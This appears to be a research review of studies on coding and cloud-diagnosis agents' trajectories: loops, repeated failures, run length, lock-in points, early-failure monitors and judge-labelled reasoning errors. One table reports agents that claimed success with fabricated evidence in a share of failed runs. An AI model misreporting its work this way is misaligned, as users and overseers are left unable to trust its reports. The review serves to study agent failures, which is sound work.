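*Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (Badertdinov and Golubev, 2026) covers 143,209 runs by 125 combinations of model, scaffold and settings, with several runs per task for many agents. But it reports each measure only as an average over the runs, not separately for failures and successes.

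The data show how much run length depends on the model's habits. On 110 shared tasks, using the same general-purpose scaffold, Opus 5 averaged 47.6 actions per run and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 12.8. On one task that both models solved in all five attempts, Opus 5 averaged 62.4 actions and GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 15.0. Much of the difference was in how the models checked and edited their work. Opus 5 ran tests about 12 times per run, while GPT-5.6 Sol ran them between 3 and 4 times. A step limit that suited one model would either interrupt the other constantly or never apply to it.

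Badertdinov and Golubev also measured the "unproductive tail" of each run, which is the number of actions after the agent's last passing test or last successful edit to a non-test file, whichever comes later. When they raised the reasoning effort of Opus 4.8 in Claude Code from its lowest setting to the highest they tested, the average run grew from 31.3 actions to 54.4, while the tail went from 6.1 to 5.6. Over half of the added actions were exploration and reading. The estimated change in the tail is imprecise (95% interval −5.6 to +2.5), but there is no sign that longer runs ended in more wasted work. Some actions in the tail are also useful, such as reviewing changes before submitting them.

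Short runs can also contain a lot of failed work. Of TraceProbe's five set-ups, OpenCode with GPT-5.4 had the shortest runs, with a median of 14 steps. It also had the highest share of failed actions, at 17.6%, and the lowest resolve rate, at 64.2%.

### Differences that remain between agents

After finding run length ambiguous, Mehtiyev and Assunção looked for habits that distinguish successful agents. They averaged each habit for each agent and correlated the averages with the agents' resolve rates. Agents that made their first edit later tended to resolve more tasks (a rank correlation of 0.68, where 1 would mean identical rankings). Agents that spent more of their first ten steps editing resolved fewer (−0.78), and agents that spent more of the run on validation resolved more (0.50).

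Task difficulty can't explain these correlations, because the agents worked on nearly the same tasks, but model strength could. Claude 3 Opus started editing immediately on both simple and complex tasks and resolved 15.1% of them. An agent using the much newer Claude Opus 4.5 started editing at about step 9 and resolved almost 80%. The newer model is better in many ways, so it's unclear from the data how much of its success comes from reading first. The sample is also only 19 agents, and some clearly don't fit the pattern. For example, Trae, using the Doubao model, resolved 78% of the tasks, though only 0.1% of its steps were validation.

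The result on early editing seems to conflict with TraceProbe's result on search loops, because the more successful agents read for nine or ten steps before their first edit, which comes close to meeting the rule for a search loop. The two results could both hold if good agents habitually read widely and every agent reads for longer when a task confuses it. Agents that edit later would then tend to be better, but a longer stretch of reading than is usual for a given agent would be a mildly bad sign for that run.

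Mehtiyev and Assunção also present two 32-step runs on the same task that are easy to confuse in a count. An agent with Kimi K2 read the code first, made a series of failed edits, and eventually got a passing test. An agent with GPT-4 edited on its first step and then alternated between edits and runtime errors until the end. A rule for detecting failed edits could have flagged both runs halfway through.

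Many failures also involve no repetition. Mehtiyev and Assunção examined 12 tasks that no agent solved, although the correct fix changed ten lines or fewer in a single file. The best agent found the right file in all 12 and edited it in 10, but it usually repaired a symptom and left the cause in place. In one case, a plotting library doubled a figure's resolution each time a user saved and reloaded it on certain screens. The agent tried to stop the display code from doubling the value, when the fix was to save the original value. The agents' patches ran and passed the tests the agents wrote, so their logs contained little reason to change course. On another of the 12 tasks, the agent wrote the correct fix and then abandoned it. A tool that pushed agents to drop an approach sooner might make that mistake more common.

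TraceProbe can compare runs on the same task. It aligns a failed run with a successful one by matching actions that have the same type, target and effect, and reports where the failed run departs from the successful one. The study has five sets of these comparisons, each between two set-ups with the same model or the same scaffold. Across the sets, the runs differed in which files the agent searched, read or edited in 38.5% to 95.0% of the pairs. They differed in edit stability, which covers rewrites and repeated failed actions, in 15.4% to 43.6%. A third kind of difference concerns dead ends and inefficient ordering late in the run. Edit stability was the least common of the three, or tied for least common, in every set.

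Even these differences may have little to do with failure. For GPT-5.4 in Codex and OpenCode, edit stability differed in 37.6% of the pairs with one failed run and in 31.4% of a broader comparison of the same two set-ups. The rating also depends on which successful run serves as the reference. Switching to the shortest successful run on each task changed the edit stability rating in 22.1% of cases.

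### Counting loops in a graph

*Process-Centric Analysis of Agentic Software Systems* (2025) counts repetition by turning each run into a graph called a Graphectory. Each distinct action (a command with its arguments) becomes one point, and arrows join the points in the order the agent acted. If the agent runs a test, edits a file and runs the same test again, the last arrow returns to the first point and closes a loop. The loop count is the number of times the agent repeats an earlier action. Like several rules in the previous section, it includes repeats even when the result changed.

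*Graphectory Viewer* (Jyu, Liu and Jabbarvand, 2026) reports how much smaller the graphs of 4,000 runs on SWE-bench Verified become when repeated actions share a point. The runs came from SWE-agent and OpenHands, each used with the same four models. The reduction averaged 14.7% and ranged from 9.6% for Claude Sonnet 4 in OpenHands to 28.2% for Devstral Small, a small coding model, in SWE-agent. Devstral's reduction in OpenHands was only 10.4%. Its developers had trained it with OpenHands, so it may have repeated itself more in SWE-agent partly because the tools were unfamiliar.

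Most of the graph measures differed significantly between resolved and unresolved runs for three of the models, but not for Claude Sonnet 4, the strongest of the four. The researchers also reduced each run to a sequence of phases (finding the bug, patching, validating) and looked for the most common pattern. On medium tasks in SWE-agent, Sonnet 4's typical successful run spent at least six steps finding the bug, then patched, validated, looked at the code again and validated again. Its typical failed run followed the same sequence but spent at least seven steps finding the bug. Devstral's successful runs on these tasks typically went through two rounds of patching and validation, and its failed runs went through three. Repetition therefore seems to be a more useful signal for weaker models, as Kumar and colleagues found for desktop agents.

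The researchers also used the graphs to find specific kinds of failed edit. One is the unresolved retry, which they define as several consecutive failed edits to a file with no later success. In the most extreme example they print, SWE-agent with Devstral sent 183 replacement commands for one file and reached its cost limit without a single success. The definition makes a link with failure almost inevitable, because it excludes an agent that fails ten times and succeeds on the eleventh. A monitor also can't apply the measure during a run, because a later edit might still succeed.

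To decide which patterns were wasteful, the researchers read a sample of 15% of the graphs, drawn equally from resolved and unresolved runs. They confirmed that several patterns in the bug-finding and patching phases were wasteful, such as scrolling back over the same lines. They judged none of the patterns their program had flagged in the validation phase to be inefficient. This supports treating repeated tests differently from repeated edits or reads.

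Error counts also need careful interpretation. A 2025 study by Zhi Chen, Wei Ma and Lingxiao Jiang, as summarised by Majgaonkar and colleagues, linked Python errors during a run to more reasoning and lower success rates. But an agent that starts by reproducing a bug causes an error on purpose, and it should see that error again after every failed fix. The number of errors in a log therefore partly reflects how hard the bug was and how often the agent tested.

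The ambiguity is smaller when a program can observe everything that matters about the agent's surroundings. *Stop Going in Circles* (2026) counts a step as repeated only if the agent had already taken the same action in the same state at least twice. Its tasks, which do not involve coding, include ALFWorld, a set of simulated household chores, and two sets called MapReader and cooking. Repeated steps occurred in 44 of 134 ALFWorld runs, and 30 of those 44 failed. Among runs with repeated steps, 61 of 64 failed in MapReader and 44 of 51 failed in cooking. Each set still had some successful runs with repeated steps, and the researchers treat repetition as a reason to offer the agent help, not as proof of failure. Coding agents are harder to check this way because their state includes the files, the installed packages and any programs still running.

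### Repeated failures in newer models

Badertdinov and Golubev define a measure that comes closer to persistence than most of those above. It counts a failed action only if the action immediately before it was the same command on the same files and also failed. In the sequence below, A and B are commands:

A fails → A fails → B fails → A succeeds → A fails

The count is 1, for the second step. The final failure doesn't add to it because A had succeeded in between. The rule excludes polling that returns a normal answer. It also excludes a test that fails again after an edit, because the edit comes between the two failures. For the same reason, it misses an agent that makes a pointless edit between identical failures.

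Badertdinov and Golubev use the measure only as one of six for telling agents apart. They compared 60 pairs of agents whose resolve rates were within one percentage point, and every pair differed clearly on at least two of the six measures. They don't report how often each model repeated failures or whether repeated failures were more common in failed runs. Their program's labels for single actions agreed with the consensus of six language models on the type of action 82.4% of the time, but this check did not cover sequences such as repeated failures.

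The newest models in that study include Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. The newest models with published repetition rates on coding tasks are Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and GLM-5, the three in TraceProbe's runs. There appear to be no published counts of repetition in coding runs by models released since September 2026. The older rates are a poor guide to how often newer models repeat themselves, because re-read churn was more than twice as high in one scaffold as in another running the same model.

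## Coding runs read and labelled by people

A person reading a log can judge things that a fixed rule can't, such as whether a repeated test made sense or which cause the agent thought it was repairing. But labelling by hand is slow. In *An Empirical Study on Failures in Automated Issue Solving*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025) spent about 100 hours of work developing the categories, then about 620 hours labelling the failures on 150 tasks. Researchers who want such labels therefore either cover few runs or have a model draft the labels for people to correct.

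### Neighbouring steps in 120 runs

Bouzenia and Pradel labelled 40 runs from each of three agents that are now old. RepairAgent used GPT-3.5 to fix bugs in Java programs, while AutoCodeRover and an early version of OpenHands worked on tasks from SWE-bench. For each pair of neighbouring steps, the researchers labelled how the second action related to the first and how the first result affected the next thought and action. They also labelled the thoughts in a similar way, for a total of about 14,000 pairs.

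An action counted as repeated if the agent took it again with the same parameters and no new effect. A result had "no influence" if it made little or no difference to the next action, for example when an agent searched the code and then proposed a fix that used nothing it had found.

| Agent | Repeated actions, successful runs | Repeated actions, failed runs | Results with no influence, successful runs | Results with no influence, failed runs |
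|---|---|---|---|---|
| RepairAgent | 5.3% | 11.3% | 0.9% | 6.5% |
| OpenHands | 0.5% | 1.3% | 2.7% | 5.3% |
| AutoCodeRover | 0% | 7.3% | 21.7% | 27.2% |

The failed runs have the higher figure in all six comparisons. These figures are shares of pairs of steps, so they understate the difference per run for RepairAgent, whose successful runs averaged 22 steps and failed runs 40. A successful run contained about one repeat and a failed run about four. RepairAgent's limit was 40 steps, so nearly all its failed runs must have reached it. Some of the extra repetition may come from those last steps, after the agent had tried its better ideas.

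Only about ten runs per agent succeeded, so the figures for successful runs are imprecise. AutoCodeRover averaged six steps per run, and the published percentages imply that its successful runs contained about 41 pairs of actions in total. At the rate seen in its failed runs, about three of those pairs would have been repeats, and all three could have come from a single run. The 0% repeat rate in its successful runs is therefore weak evidence that successful runs don't repeat actions. Nor was every labelled problem more common in failed runs, as RepairAgent misread results slightly more often in its successful runs (4.0%) than in its failed ones (3.3%).

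Labels on neighbouring steps also don't show when an agent returns to the same failed approach every few steps. To find longer patterns, Bouzenia and Pradel sorted the actions into eight types and counted sequences of four. RepairAgent's failed runs often contained four attempted fixes in a row, while its successful runs mixed fixes with reading and explanation. But RepairAgent has to test every fix it writes, so four fixes in a row may also be four reasonable guesses.

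On a bug called Compress_13, RepairAgent found a fix and wrote at step 5 that all the tests had passed. It meant to refine the fix but submitted an empty one. At step 6 it wrote that its previous fixes had not worked and that the bug was still there. The run continued until step 38, although the correct patch was in the log the whole time. This was a failure to update, because the agent kept a belief that an earlier test result contradicted. The run would be hard to understand from its actions alone. A rule for repeated actions might have flagged some of the later attempts, but it couldn't have shown that the agent had already solved the problem.

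### Unproductive loops in failed repairs

Liu and colleagues compared two agents, OpenHands and a simpler set-up from Anthropic, with Agentless, a program that sends the model through a fixed series of stages. All three used Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The researchers sampled 150 tasks from SWE-bench Verified that at least one of the three had failed, and two people labelled each case. The two labellers agreed fairly well on the type of failure and the step at which it emerged, with a kappa of 0.72 to 0.77. The final set contains 342 failures, since one task could have several.

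The label for persistence, "non-progressive iteration", covers an agent that edits the same piece of code again and again without meaningful progress, often producing nearly identical patches with a renamed variable or a moved condition. Another label, "blind strategy switching", covers an agent that drops its approach after one failed attempt and tries something unrelated. Anyone who uses both labels has to judge how long a good engineer would have stayed with the first idea, because the log doesn't contain that information.

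Each agent had a problem while testing and revising its patch in about half of the tasks it failed. This stage accounted for 27% of OpenHands' failures on easy tasks and 64% on hard ones. Loops must account for a smaller share, because these figures also include broken test environments and misread test results. Misread results were the most common problem, and an agent that mistakes a failing test for a passing one is more likely to stop early than to loop.

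Liu and colleagues also found that failed tasks took about 3.5 times as many steps as successful ones, which they attribute to agents getting stuck. With OpenHands, 80% of successful runs ended within 25 rounds and 80% of failed runs within 54. But they didn't compare runs on the same task, and Mehtiyev and Assunção found that the difference in length reverses in same-task comparisons, so the hand labels are better evidence of loops than the step counts. When Liu and colleagues added a second model to review the agent's plans, the pair solved 24 of 108 tasks that OpenHands had failed, so at least some of those tasks were within the model's ability.

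### Three points in a failed run

Zhao and colleagues labelled far more runs, and recorded the type of each failure and when it began. Their data set has 1,184 failed and 610 successful runs on 89 Terminal-Bench tasks. It covers seven models from 2025 (Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 Coder, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2 and Devstral 2), each in three scaffolds. About 71% of the runs came from an earlier public collection. They left out runs that timed out or ended abnormally, which may have removed some of the runs where agents were most persistent.

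Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels for each failed run and cited evidence for them. Two people then read the whole run and settled the labels. Their agreement, measured by kappa, was 0.83 for the cause of the failure and at least 0.94 for its timing, using a version of kappa that gives partial credit for near misses. These figures are high, but both readers started from the same draft, which probably increased their agreement.

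Each failed run has three timestamps:

| Timestamp | Meaning | Median step |
|---|---|---|
| t_err | The decisive error, which in hindsight determined that the run would fail | 7 |
| t_lock | Lock-in, after which the readers saw no correct recovery | about 12 |
| t_obs | The first observable sign of the error, if there was one | about 16 |

The median failed run had 27 steps, so the decisive error usually came in the first third of the run. The median gap between the decisive error and lock-in was one step, although the table may seem to show that agents typically had five steps to recover. The gap was zero in 39% of failed runs and longer than ten steps in 20% (239 runs).

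The first sign can come before or after lock-in. In the run where an agent built a website in the wrong directory, Zhao and colleagues put lock-in at step 6 and the first sign 17 steps later.

### What agents did after lock-in

Zhao and colleagues gave each failed run one label for the steps after lock-in, based on what the agent spent most of those steps doing and whether it recognised that something was wrong. They call all of these steps wasted.

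| Main behaviour after lock-in | Share of failed runs | Share of wasted steps | Median steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs the wrong problem | 24% | 39% | 21 |
| Keeps repeating the same approach | 15% | 29% | 17 |
| Runs checks that can't change the outcome | 28% | 15% | 9 |
| Claims success with fabricated evidence | 15% | 13% | 8 |
| Gives up immediately | 18% | 4% | 2 |

In 39% of the failed runs, the agent repaired the wrong problem or repeated the same approach, and these runs accounted for 68% of the wasted steps. Repairing the wrong problem was more common than repetition and wasted more steps. Agents that repaired the wrong problem detected that something had failed and tried plausible repairs, but they misidentified the cause.

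The share of wasted steps measures persistence only roughly, because it counts from lock-in rather than from the first sign of trouble. In the website run, steps 7 to 22 count as wasted even though the readers saw no warning in them. Giving each run a single label can also hide persistence. An agent that repeats a command ten times and then spends twenty steps on pointless checks is labelled only as checking. Single labels also undercount fabrication, which was the main behaviour in 15% of failed runs but occurred in 26%.

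A larger gap is that successful runs did not receive these labels, so readers can't calculate how often repairing the wrong problem ends in failure. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of successful runs, and some of them may also have repaired the wrong problem for a while. The paper also doesn't break down the behaviours by model, so it doesn't show whether stronger models persist less.

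Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed attempts. Zhao and colleagues suggest that an agent should stop and reconsider once a repair takes longer than a typical successful one. A strict limit at the median could stop up to about half of the recoveries that would have succeeded.

### Error signals and how agents responded

Zhao and colleagues found an observable error signal about as often in failed runs (72%) as in successful ones (74%). But before lock-in, agents responded to at least one signal in only 37% of failed runs, compared with 92% of successful ones. The 92% must be a share of the runs that had a signal, since only 74% of successful runs did.

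This seems to conflict with the causes the readers assigned to the decisive errors. "Ignored signal" accounts for only 4.1% of them, or about 49 runs. False premises were the most common cause (30.7%), followed by missing knowledge (24.0%) and neglect of a stated requirement (14.9%).

The two figures describe different parts of a run, so they don't conflict. Each failed run has one decisive error, and an ignored signal caused that error in 4.1% of failed runs. The response rate measures what the agent did when signals appeared, regardless of what caused the decisive error. If the 37% is also a share of the runs with a signal, the agent didn't respond to any signal before lock-in in more than 500 failed runs. In at least nine out of ten of those runs, something other than an ignored signal caused the decisive error.

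Both happened in the run where the agent without `sudo` tried to create the directory /srv/shared. At step 2, according to Zhao and colleagues, it adopted the false premise that it lacked permission. From step 5 it worked without `sudo`, building the shared directory inside its own home directory, setting the owner and group, and applying the access rules.

That home directory was /root, which belongs to the administrator's account, so the agent already had the rights it thought it lacked. It never went back to /srv/shared. At the end it checked the access rules on a directory in the wrong location and found them in place. Evidence against the agent's premise accumulated in the log, but the table of causes counts this run as a false premise, not an ignored signal.

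Like *Failure as a Process*, *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* (Rahman, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that the visible errors differ from the ones that start a failure. People marked the first mistake in 2,518 runs, and judge models sorted the mistakes by type. Faulty actions, such as invalid or repeated commands, made up 45% of all mistakes, but only about a third of these were new errors. The rest followed from an earlier mistake. Among reasoning mistakes, 69% were new. The judges agreed poorly on narrow categories (a kappa of 0.30), so the study doesn't provide a reliable figure for repeated commands alone.

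The difference between 92% and 37% probably overstates how much better successful agents were at responding. In failed runs, the count stops at lock-in, typically around step 12, but the first sign of the decisive error typically came around step 16, so many of these agents may have had little to respond to before then. Successful runs have no lock-in, so their agents had the whole run to respond. Also, a response that works can turn a failing run into a success, which guarantees some link between responding and succeeding.

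Noticing a mistake also isn't enough to correct it. In the data that Rahman and colleagues studied, agents on SWE-bench tasks overlooked their first mistake 76% of the time but still solved 72% of tasks. Agents on terminal tasks usually noticed theirs but solved only 19% of tasks. The researchers attribute the difference to feedback, since a test suite can lead an agent to a correct fix even if the agent never recognises its mistake. They describe these comparisons as directional because the samples are small.

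### A monitor that reads the run as it happens

All of these labels come from people who had the complete log. To test whether a failure is recognisable earlier, Zhao and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 only the first part of a run and asked whether the run had already passed lock-in. They used 2,659 such extracts from 300 failed and 300 successful runs, and didn't tell the model how the runs had ended. In one version they gave it only the name of the task along with the extract, and in another they added the main requirements.

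The monitor was usually right when it raised an alarm, with a precision of 82%. But it missed most failures, with a recall of 18.2% with the task name and 28.8% with the requirements. The median lead time was zero, so a typical alarm came at lock-in. The monitor raised an alarm before lock-in in only 3.7% to 8.7% of failures.

The requirements helped most with failures that looked fine without them:

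| Cause of the failure | Recall with task name only | Recall with requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Problem in the environment | 38% | 42% |
| False premise | 15% | 32% |
| Gap in capability | 12% | 30% |
| Neglected requirement | 3% | 22% |

An agent that saves its results in the wrong format can still run smoothly to the end, and a monitor can detect the error only if its input specifies the format the user wanted. Gemini CLI's loop detector had a similar problem when its prompt left out the user's request.

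The monitor's precision would be lower for an agent that rarely fails. It raised false alarms on 2% to 3% of early extracts from successful runs. Suppose it checks 1,000 runs once each, 100 of them fail, and its recall and false-alarm rate stay the same. It would catch about 29 failures and interrupt 18 to 27 successful runs, for a precision of 52% to 62%. Checking every run repeatedly would probably add false alarms.

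Other attempts at early warning have had similar trouble. *Strained Coherence* (2026) reports a detector that flagged 16 of 44 runs, and 15 of those 16 failed. In those 15, the first flag came at a median of 84% of the way through. Srinivasan, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Continue or Restart?*, trained several kinds of model on the early parts of 147,002 coding runs. After 20,000 tokens, their neural monitor was no better than chance (AUROC 0.50) at telling successful attempts from failed ones at the same task. By then, 88% of the agents in the largest of their four collections had run a test.

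That result is a little surprising if failures usually begin by step 7, because the early part of a failed run should then differ from that of a successful one. The difference may be real but hard to see, as in the website run. Or the early errors may have been less decisive than they seemed to readers who knew the outcome.

### How reliable hindsight is

Zhao and colleagues collected only one run per task for each combination of model and scaffold, so their data can't show that a run was beyond recovery at lock-in. Suppose an agent at step 10 would solve the task in four out of ten continuations, and the recorded run is one of the six that fail. Someone labelling the run sees no correct recovery after step 10 and may mark lock-in at that step, although the agent still had a 40% chance of solving the task.

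The website run looks recoverable well after its lock-in at step 6. Even at step 23, when git reported the error, the agent could probably have copied the finished pages into the repository and committed them.

To measure such chances directly, Shen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Executable Prefix Values for Locating Agent Failures*, restarted agents from points inside their own failed runs. They rebuilt the state of the container by executing the recorded commands again and checking that the output matched. Then they gave the agent the original log up to that step and let it continue with the remaining budget. They did this many times from each point and counted how often the patch passed. This gives an estimate of

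V(hₜ) = Pr[success | hₜ, remaining budget]

where hₜ is the history up to step t. The drop at a step is V(hₜ₋₁) − V(hₜ), and the decisive step is the one with the largest drop. They define the point of no return as the first step from which the upper confidence limit on V stays at or below 15%. One failed run took about 331 continuations to analyse.

The main test used 47 failed runs by Qwen3.6-27B on SWE-bench Verified. Every run had a point of no return, which supports the idea behind lock-in. The decisive step came at a median of 28% of the way through the run, which fits the finding that failures start early. But the point of no return came a median of 6 steps later, whereas readers found a one-step gap on Terminal-Bench. The two gaps aren't directly comparable, because the agents and tasks differ and the 15% threshold is strict. Still, the longer gap is consistent with readers tending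 to place lock-in too early.

Shen and colleagues also asked a person with a software background to mark the first mistake in 30 of the failed runs. The person, who wasn't told which runs had failed, marked a mistake in 23 of them. Only two of these marks fell where the chance of success dropped most. Three came before the drop, eight after it, and ten after the point of no return. The researchers measured V before and after ten of the marked steps and found no drop at five, so a step can look like a serious mistake without lowering the chance of success. Four judge models did no better than the person, identifying the decisive step in 7 of 188 answers. The human marking is not a direct test of lock-in labels, since a first mistake can be harmless, and only one person did it.

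Many runs may have no decisive step. In 30 of the 47 failures, the chance of success fell gradually over several steps, and no single drop accounted for half of the loss. The same was true of 40 out of 60 failures by a weaker model. Rahman and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by reading the runs. Their labellers had to judge each step on what the agent knew at the time, and they found no single turning point in about 43% of the failed runs. Zhao and colleagues assigned a decisive error to every failed run, even though both studies took many of their terminal logs from the same public collection. Some of those errors are therefore probably just the most noticeable step in a gradual decline.

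These doubts matter more for the median of step 7 and the monitor's lead time, because both depend on exact timestamps. It is easier to recognise that an agent spent 20 steps repairing the wrong component. Moving lock-in by a few steps would rarely change that label, though it would change the number of wasted steps.

Even an accurate timestamp wouldn't show why an agent persisted. *Attributing Agent Failures to Their History Needs an Executed Counterfactual* (Pakhomov and Nijkamp, 2026) argues that a label on a finished log can't distinguish a cause of failure from something that merely accompanies it. Pakhomov and Nijkamp propose saving the agent's state partway through a run, changing one thing in the history and letting the same agent continue. In the `sudo` run, for example, a researcher could leave the files as they were, remove the agent's statement that it lacked permission, and see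 whether the agent returned to /srv/shared. Shen and colleagues restart runs without changing the history, so their method can show where the chance of success drops, but not why.

Restarts also need careful checking. Pakhomov and Nijkamp restored saved states in a test environment where tools failed at random 20% of the time. In 20 of 24 cases the restored run diverged from the original, because the saved copy didn't include the position of the random number generator. The copies all matched one another, so comparing them would not have revealed this. Shen and colleagues avoided such errors by comparing each rebuilt step with the recorded one. They could rebuild only 74% of the runs they tried, because commands in the rest printed something different each time.

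## Cloud-fault diagnoses labelled by a judge model

*Stalled, Biased, and Confused* (Riddell, Riddell et al., 2026) used GPT-5 as a judge to label 3,073 logs of other models trying to diagnose faults in cloud systems. Three of the 16 labels describe kinds of persistence: anchoring on one explanation, repetition without progress, and failure to update a belief. Runs with any of these labels were much less likely to contain the right diagnosis. It is less clear how much the persistence caused the wrong diagnoses, partly because the judge was given the true cause of every fault when it applied the labels.

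### A simplified diagnosis task

To test a model's reasoning without making it search through raw monitoring data, Riddell and colleagues first ran ordinary anomaly detection and gave the model a list of alerts. For example, a metric such as memory use triggered an alert when it moved more than three standard deviations from its mean. The model also had a graph of the system, in which points stand for services, databases and machines, and arrows stand for relations such as "calls" or "runs on".

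The model had to use the alerts and the map to produce three hypotheses, ranked by likelihood. Each named a faulty component, a type of fault and a path the fault could have spread along, with a justification. Suppose a shop's checkout service responds slowly and the machine it runs on shows unusual disk activity. A good first hypothesis might be a disk fault on that machine, which affected the checkout service because the machine hosts it.

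The agents had six lookup tools, which could list a component's alerts and neighbours or find the paths between two components. The same lookup always returned the same answer, so an agent had no reason to repeat one. The agents couldn't try a repair to see whether it worked, which is how an engineer often learns that a diagnosis is wrong.

The faults came from two public datasets. Each case had a single fault, which researchers had deliberately introduced into a demonstration system.

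| Dataset | Faults used | Components on the map | Possible fault locations | Fault types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GAIA | 152 | 24 | 10 | 5 |
| OpenRCA (its "Market" part) | 148 | 60 | 56 | 15 |

GAIA originally had 16,205 faults, 95.5% of them session timeouts. Riddell and colleagues cut it down to balance the fault types and added time-shifted copies of some rare faults, so the resulting 152 cases are not all independent.

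They tested six open models with 3 billion to 104 billion parameters and compared three workflows. In the single-pass workflow, the model receives all the alerts and the whole map at once and answers without using tools. In ReAct, the model chooses its next step after seeing each result. For example, it might look up the checkout service, learn which machine hosts it and then look up that machine. In Plan-and-Execute, the model first writes a plan for the whole investigation, then carries out the steps and revises the plan based on the results.

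Five models ran in all three workflows. DeepSeek-R1 ran only in the single-pass workflow because it couldn't call tools. Testing 300 faults with each of the 16 combinations of model and workflow, in four input formats, produced 19,200 runs. The researchers drew the logs for the judge from these runs. The full study had 48,000 runs and took 228 days of computing time. Most of the additional runs seem to be repeats with one kind of alert removed.

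### Why tools rarely helped

The next table gives the share of runs in which at least one of the three hypotheses named both the right component and the right type of fault.

| Model | GAIA: single pass | GAIA: ReAct | GAIA: Plan-and-Execute | OpenRCA: single pass | OpenRCA: ReAct | OpenRCA: Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3B) | 10% | 9% | 1% | 0.7% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen 3 (4B) | 34% | 29% | 3% | 4.1% | 8.3% | 0.3% |
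| Qwen 3 (32B) | 36% | 35% | 30% | 7.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |
| Llama 3.3 (70B) | 29% | 31% | 29% | 2.0% | 1.7% | 1.4% |
| Command R+ (104B) | 27% | 26% | 20% | 1.9% | 1.5% | 1.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 (70B) | 33% | – | – | 2.5% | – | – |
| Random guessing | 6% | 6% | 6% | 0.4% | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Plan-and-Execute never beat a single pass, and ReAct did so in only three of ten comparisons. This is partly because the experiment put the whole map in the single-pass prompt, while the agents had to look it up piece by piece, so their tools gave them no information that the single-pass model lacked. In a real outage, tools return new measurements, and the map of a large system may not fit in a prompt, which is why Riddell and colleagues accept that agents will need to explore.

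Small models also had trouble running the workflow. Under Plan-and-Execute, 87.3% of Qwen 3 (4B)'s runs and 77.3% of Llama 3.2's ended in an execution error, such as reaching the scaffold's limit of 50 steps. Qwen 3 (4B) often used no tools, and it consulted the map in only 23.4% of its ReAct runs.

Exploring helped some models trace how a fault spread. On GAIA, the share of Llama 3.3's runs with a possible path on the map rose from 61% in a single pass to 73% under ReAct and 78% under Plan-and-Execute. On average, ReAct took 40% longer than a single pass, and Plan-and-Execute took more than four times as long.

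### The labels and how often they appeared

To develop the labels, Riddell and colleagues read 30 outputs and noted recurring problems. In each of seven rounds that followed, a person and a judge model labelled the same 20 new outputs, and the researchers used the new cases and disagreements to revise the definitions. GPT-5 then labelled about 100 logs for each combination of dataset, model and workflow. It could give a log several labels and had to quote the passage that justified each one.

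The working definitions of the three labels for persistence are as follows.

| Label | When the judge applies it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Anchoring | The agent settles early on one explanation and considers fewer than two reasonable alternatives, or drops planned checks without good reason | It plans to check three services and checks only one |
| Repetition | The agent repeats the same plan or deliberation in successive replies, which stalls the analysis or leaves checks undone | Several replies open with the same list of intended checks and add little |
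| Failure to update | A later tool result contradicts a claim, and the agent doesn't revise it | A lookup shows that a data store is healthy, but the final answer still blames it |

Only the "failure to update" label requires evidence against what the agent believes. An agent can anchor on an explanation even when nothing in the log contradicts it. The repetition label covers repetition in what the agent writes, not in its tool calls. According to the judge's instructions, such repetition typically follows a reply that was cut off, so some of it may be caused by a limit on output length.

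Riddell (2026), in *Grounded or Guessing?*, a master's thesis on the same runs, gives the share of logs with each label.

| Label | Single pass | ReAct | Plan-and-Execute |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repetition | 0% | 25.3% | 25.9% |
| Anchoring | 3.5% | 23.8% | 18.0% |
| Failure to update | 0.1% | 4.7% | 12.7% |

A model that answers in one pass has no earlier reply to repeat and receives no tool result that could contradict it, so comparing it with the agentic workflows doesn't show that tools make models persist. The judge was also told to mark anchoring only where the model had an opportunity to explore. The comparison between the two agentic workflows is more informative. Failure to update was almost three times as common under Plan-and-Execute as under the other workflow, perhaps because the model kept following a written plan that contained an early mistake. But Plan-and-Execute runs also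 took longer, so they may have offered more chances for a result to contradict an earlier claim.

Two authors independently checked the labels on 30 logs, and the paper gives a kappa of 0.92. The paper doesn't make clear whether this measures their agreement with each other or with the judge, although the University of Waterloo's *LLM reasoning failures in cloud root cause analysis* describes the judge as validated against human annotations. If the reviewers could see the judge's labels, that probably raised their agreement, as the shared drafts did in Zhao and colleagues' study.

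The sample is also too small to check the persistence labels separately. At the rates in the table, 30 random logs would include about five with repetition, four with anchoring and one or two with failure to update. Most of the agreement must therefore be on other labels, such as insufficient evidence, which the judge applied to most logs in every workflow.

### The drop in correct diagnoses

Riddell and colleagues compared how often runs were correct with and without each label. For anchoring, repetition and failure to update, runs with the label were correct less often than runs without it, by at least 15 percentage points. The relative risk, which here is the rate of correct diagnoses with the label divided by the rate without it, was below 0.55. These results held for finding the component, the type of fault and both together. A fourth label, for an arbitrary choice of evidence, had a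 similar result.

An invented set of 400 runs shows the size of such a gap.

| | Correct | Wrong | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the label | 18 | 82 | 18% |
| Without the label | 99 | 201 | 33% |

Labelled runs are right 18% of the time and unlabelled runs 33%, a risk difference of −15 percentage points and a relative risk of about 0.545. A labelled run is therefore about 45% less likely to be right, but only 22% more likely to be wrong (82% ÷ 67% = 1.22), because most runs are wrong with or without the label. An alarm based on this label would have a precision of 82%, only slightly better than the 71% expected from flagging runs at random. Its recall would be 29%, meaning it would catch 29% of the wrong runs.

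The published comparison combines the two datasets, which hides a large difference between them. On OpenRCA, no model in any workflow got more than 8.8% of complete diagnoses right, so a 15-point drop was barely possible there. The drop in complete diagnoses must come mostly from GAIA, or from labels being more common on OpenRCA, the harder dataset.

### Repetition under Plan-and-Execute

Repetition was about equally common in the two agentic workflows, but it was more strongly linked to wrong answers under Plan-and-Execute. The relative risk of a correct answer, comparing repetitive runs with other runs, was about 0.38 lower than under ReAct. For example, if repetitive ReAct runs were right 70% as often as other ReAct runs, repetitive Plan-and-Execute runs would be right about 32% as often as other Plan-and-Execute runs.

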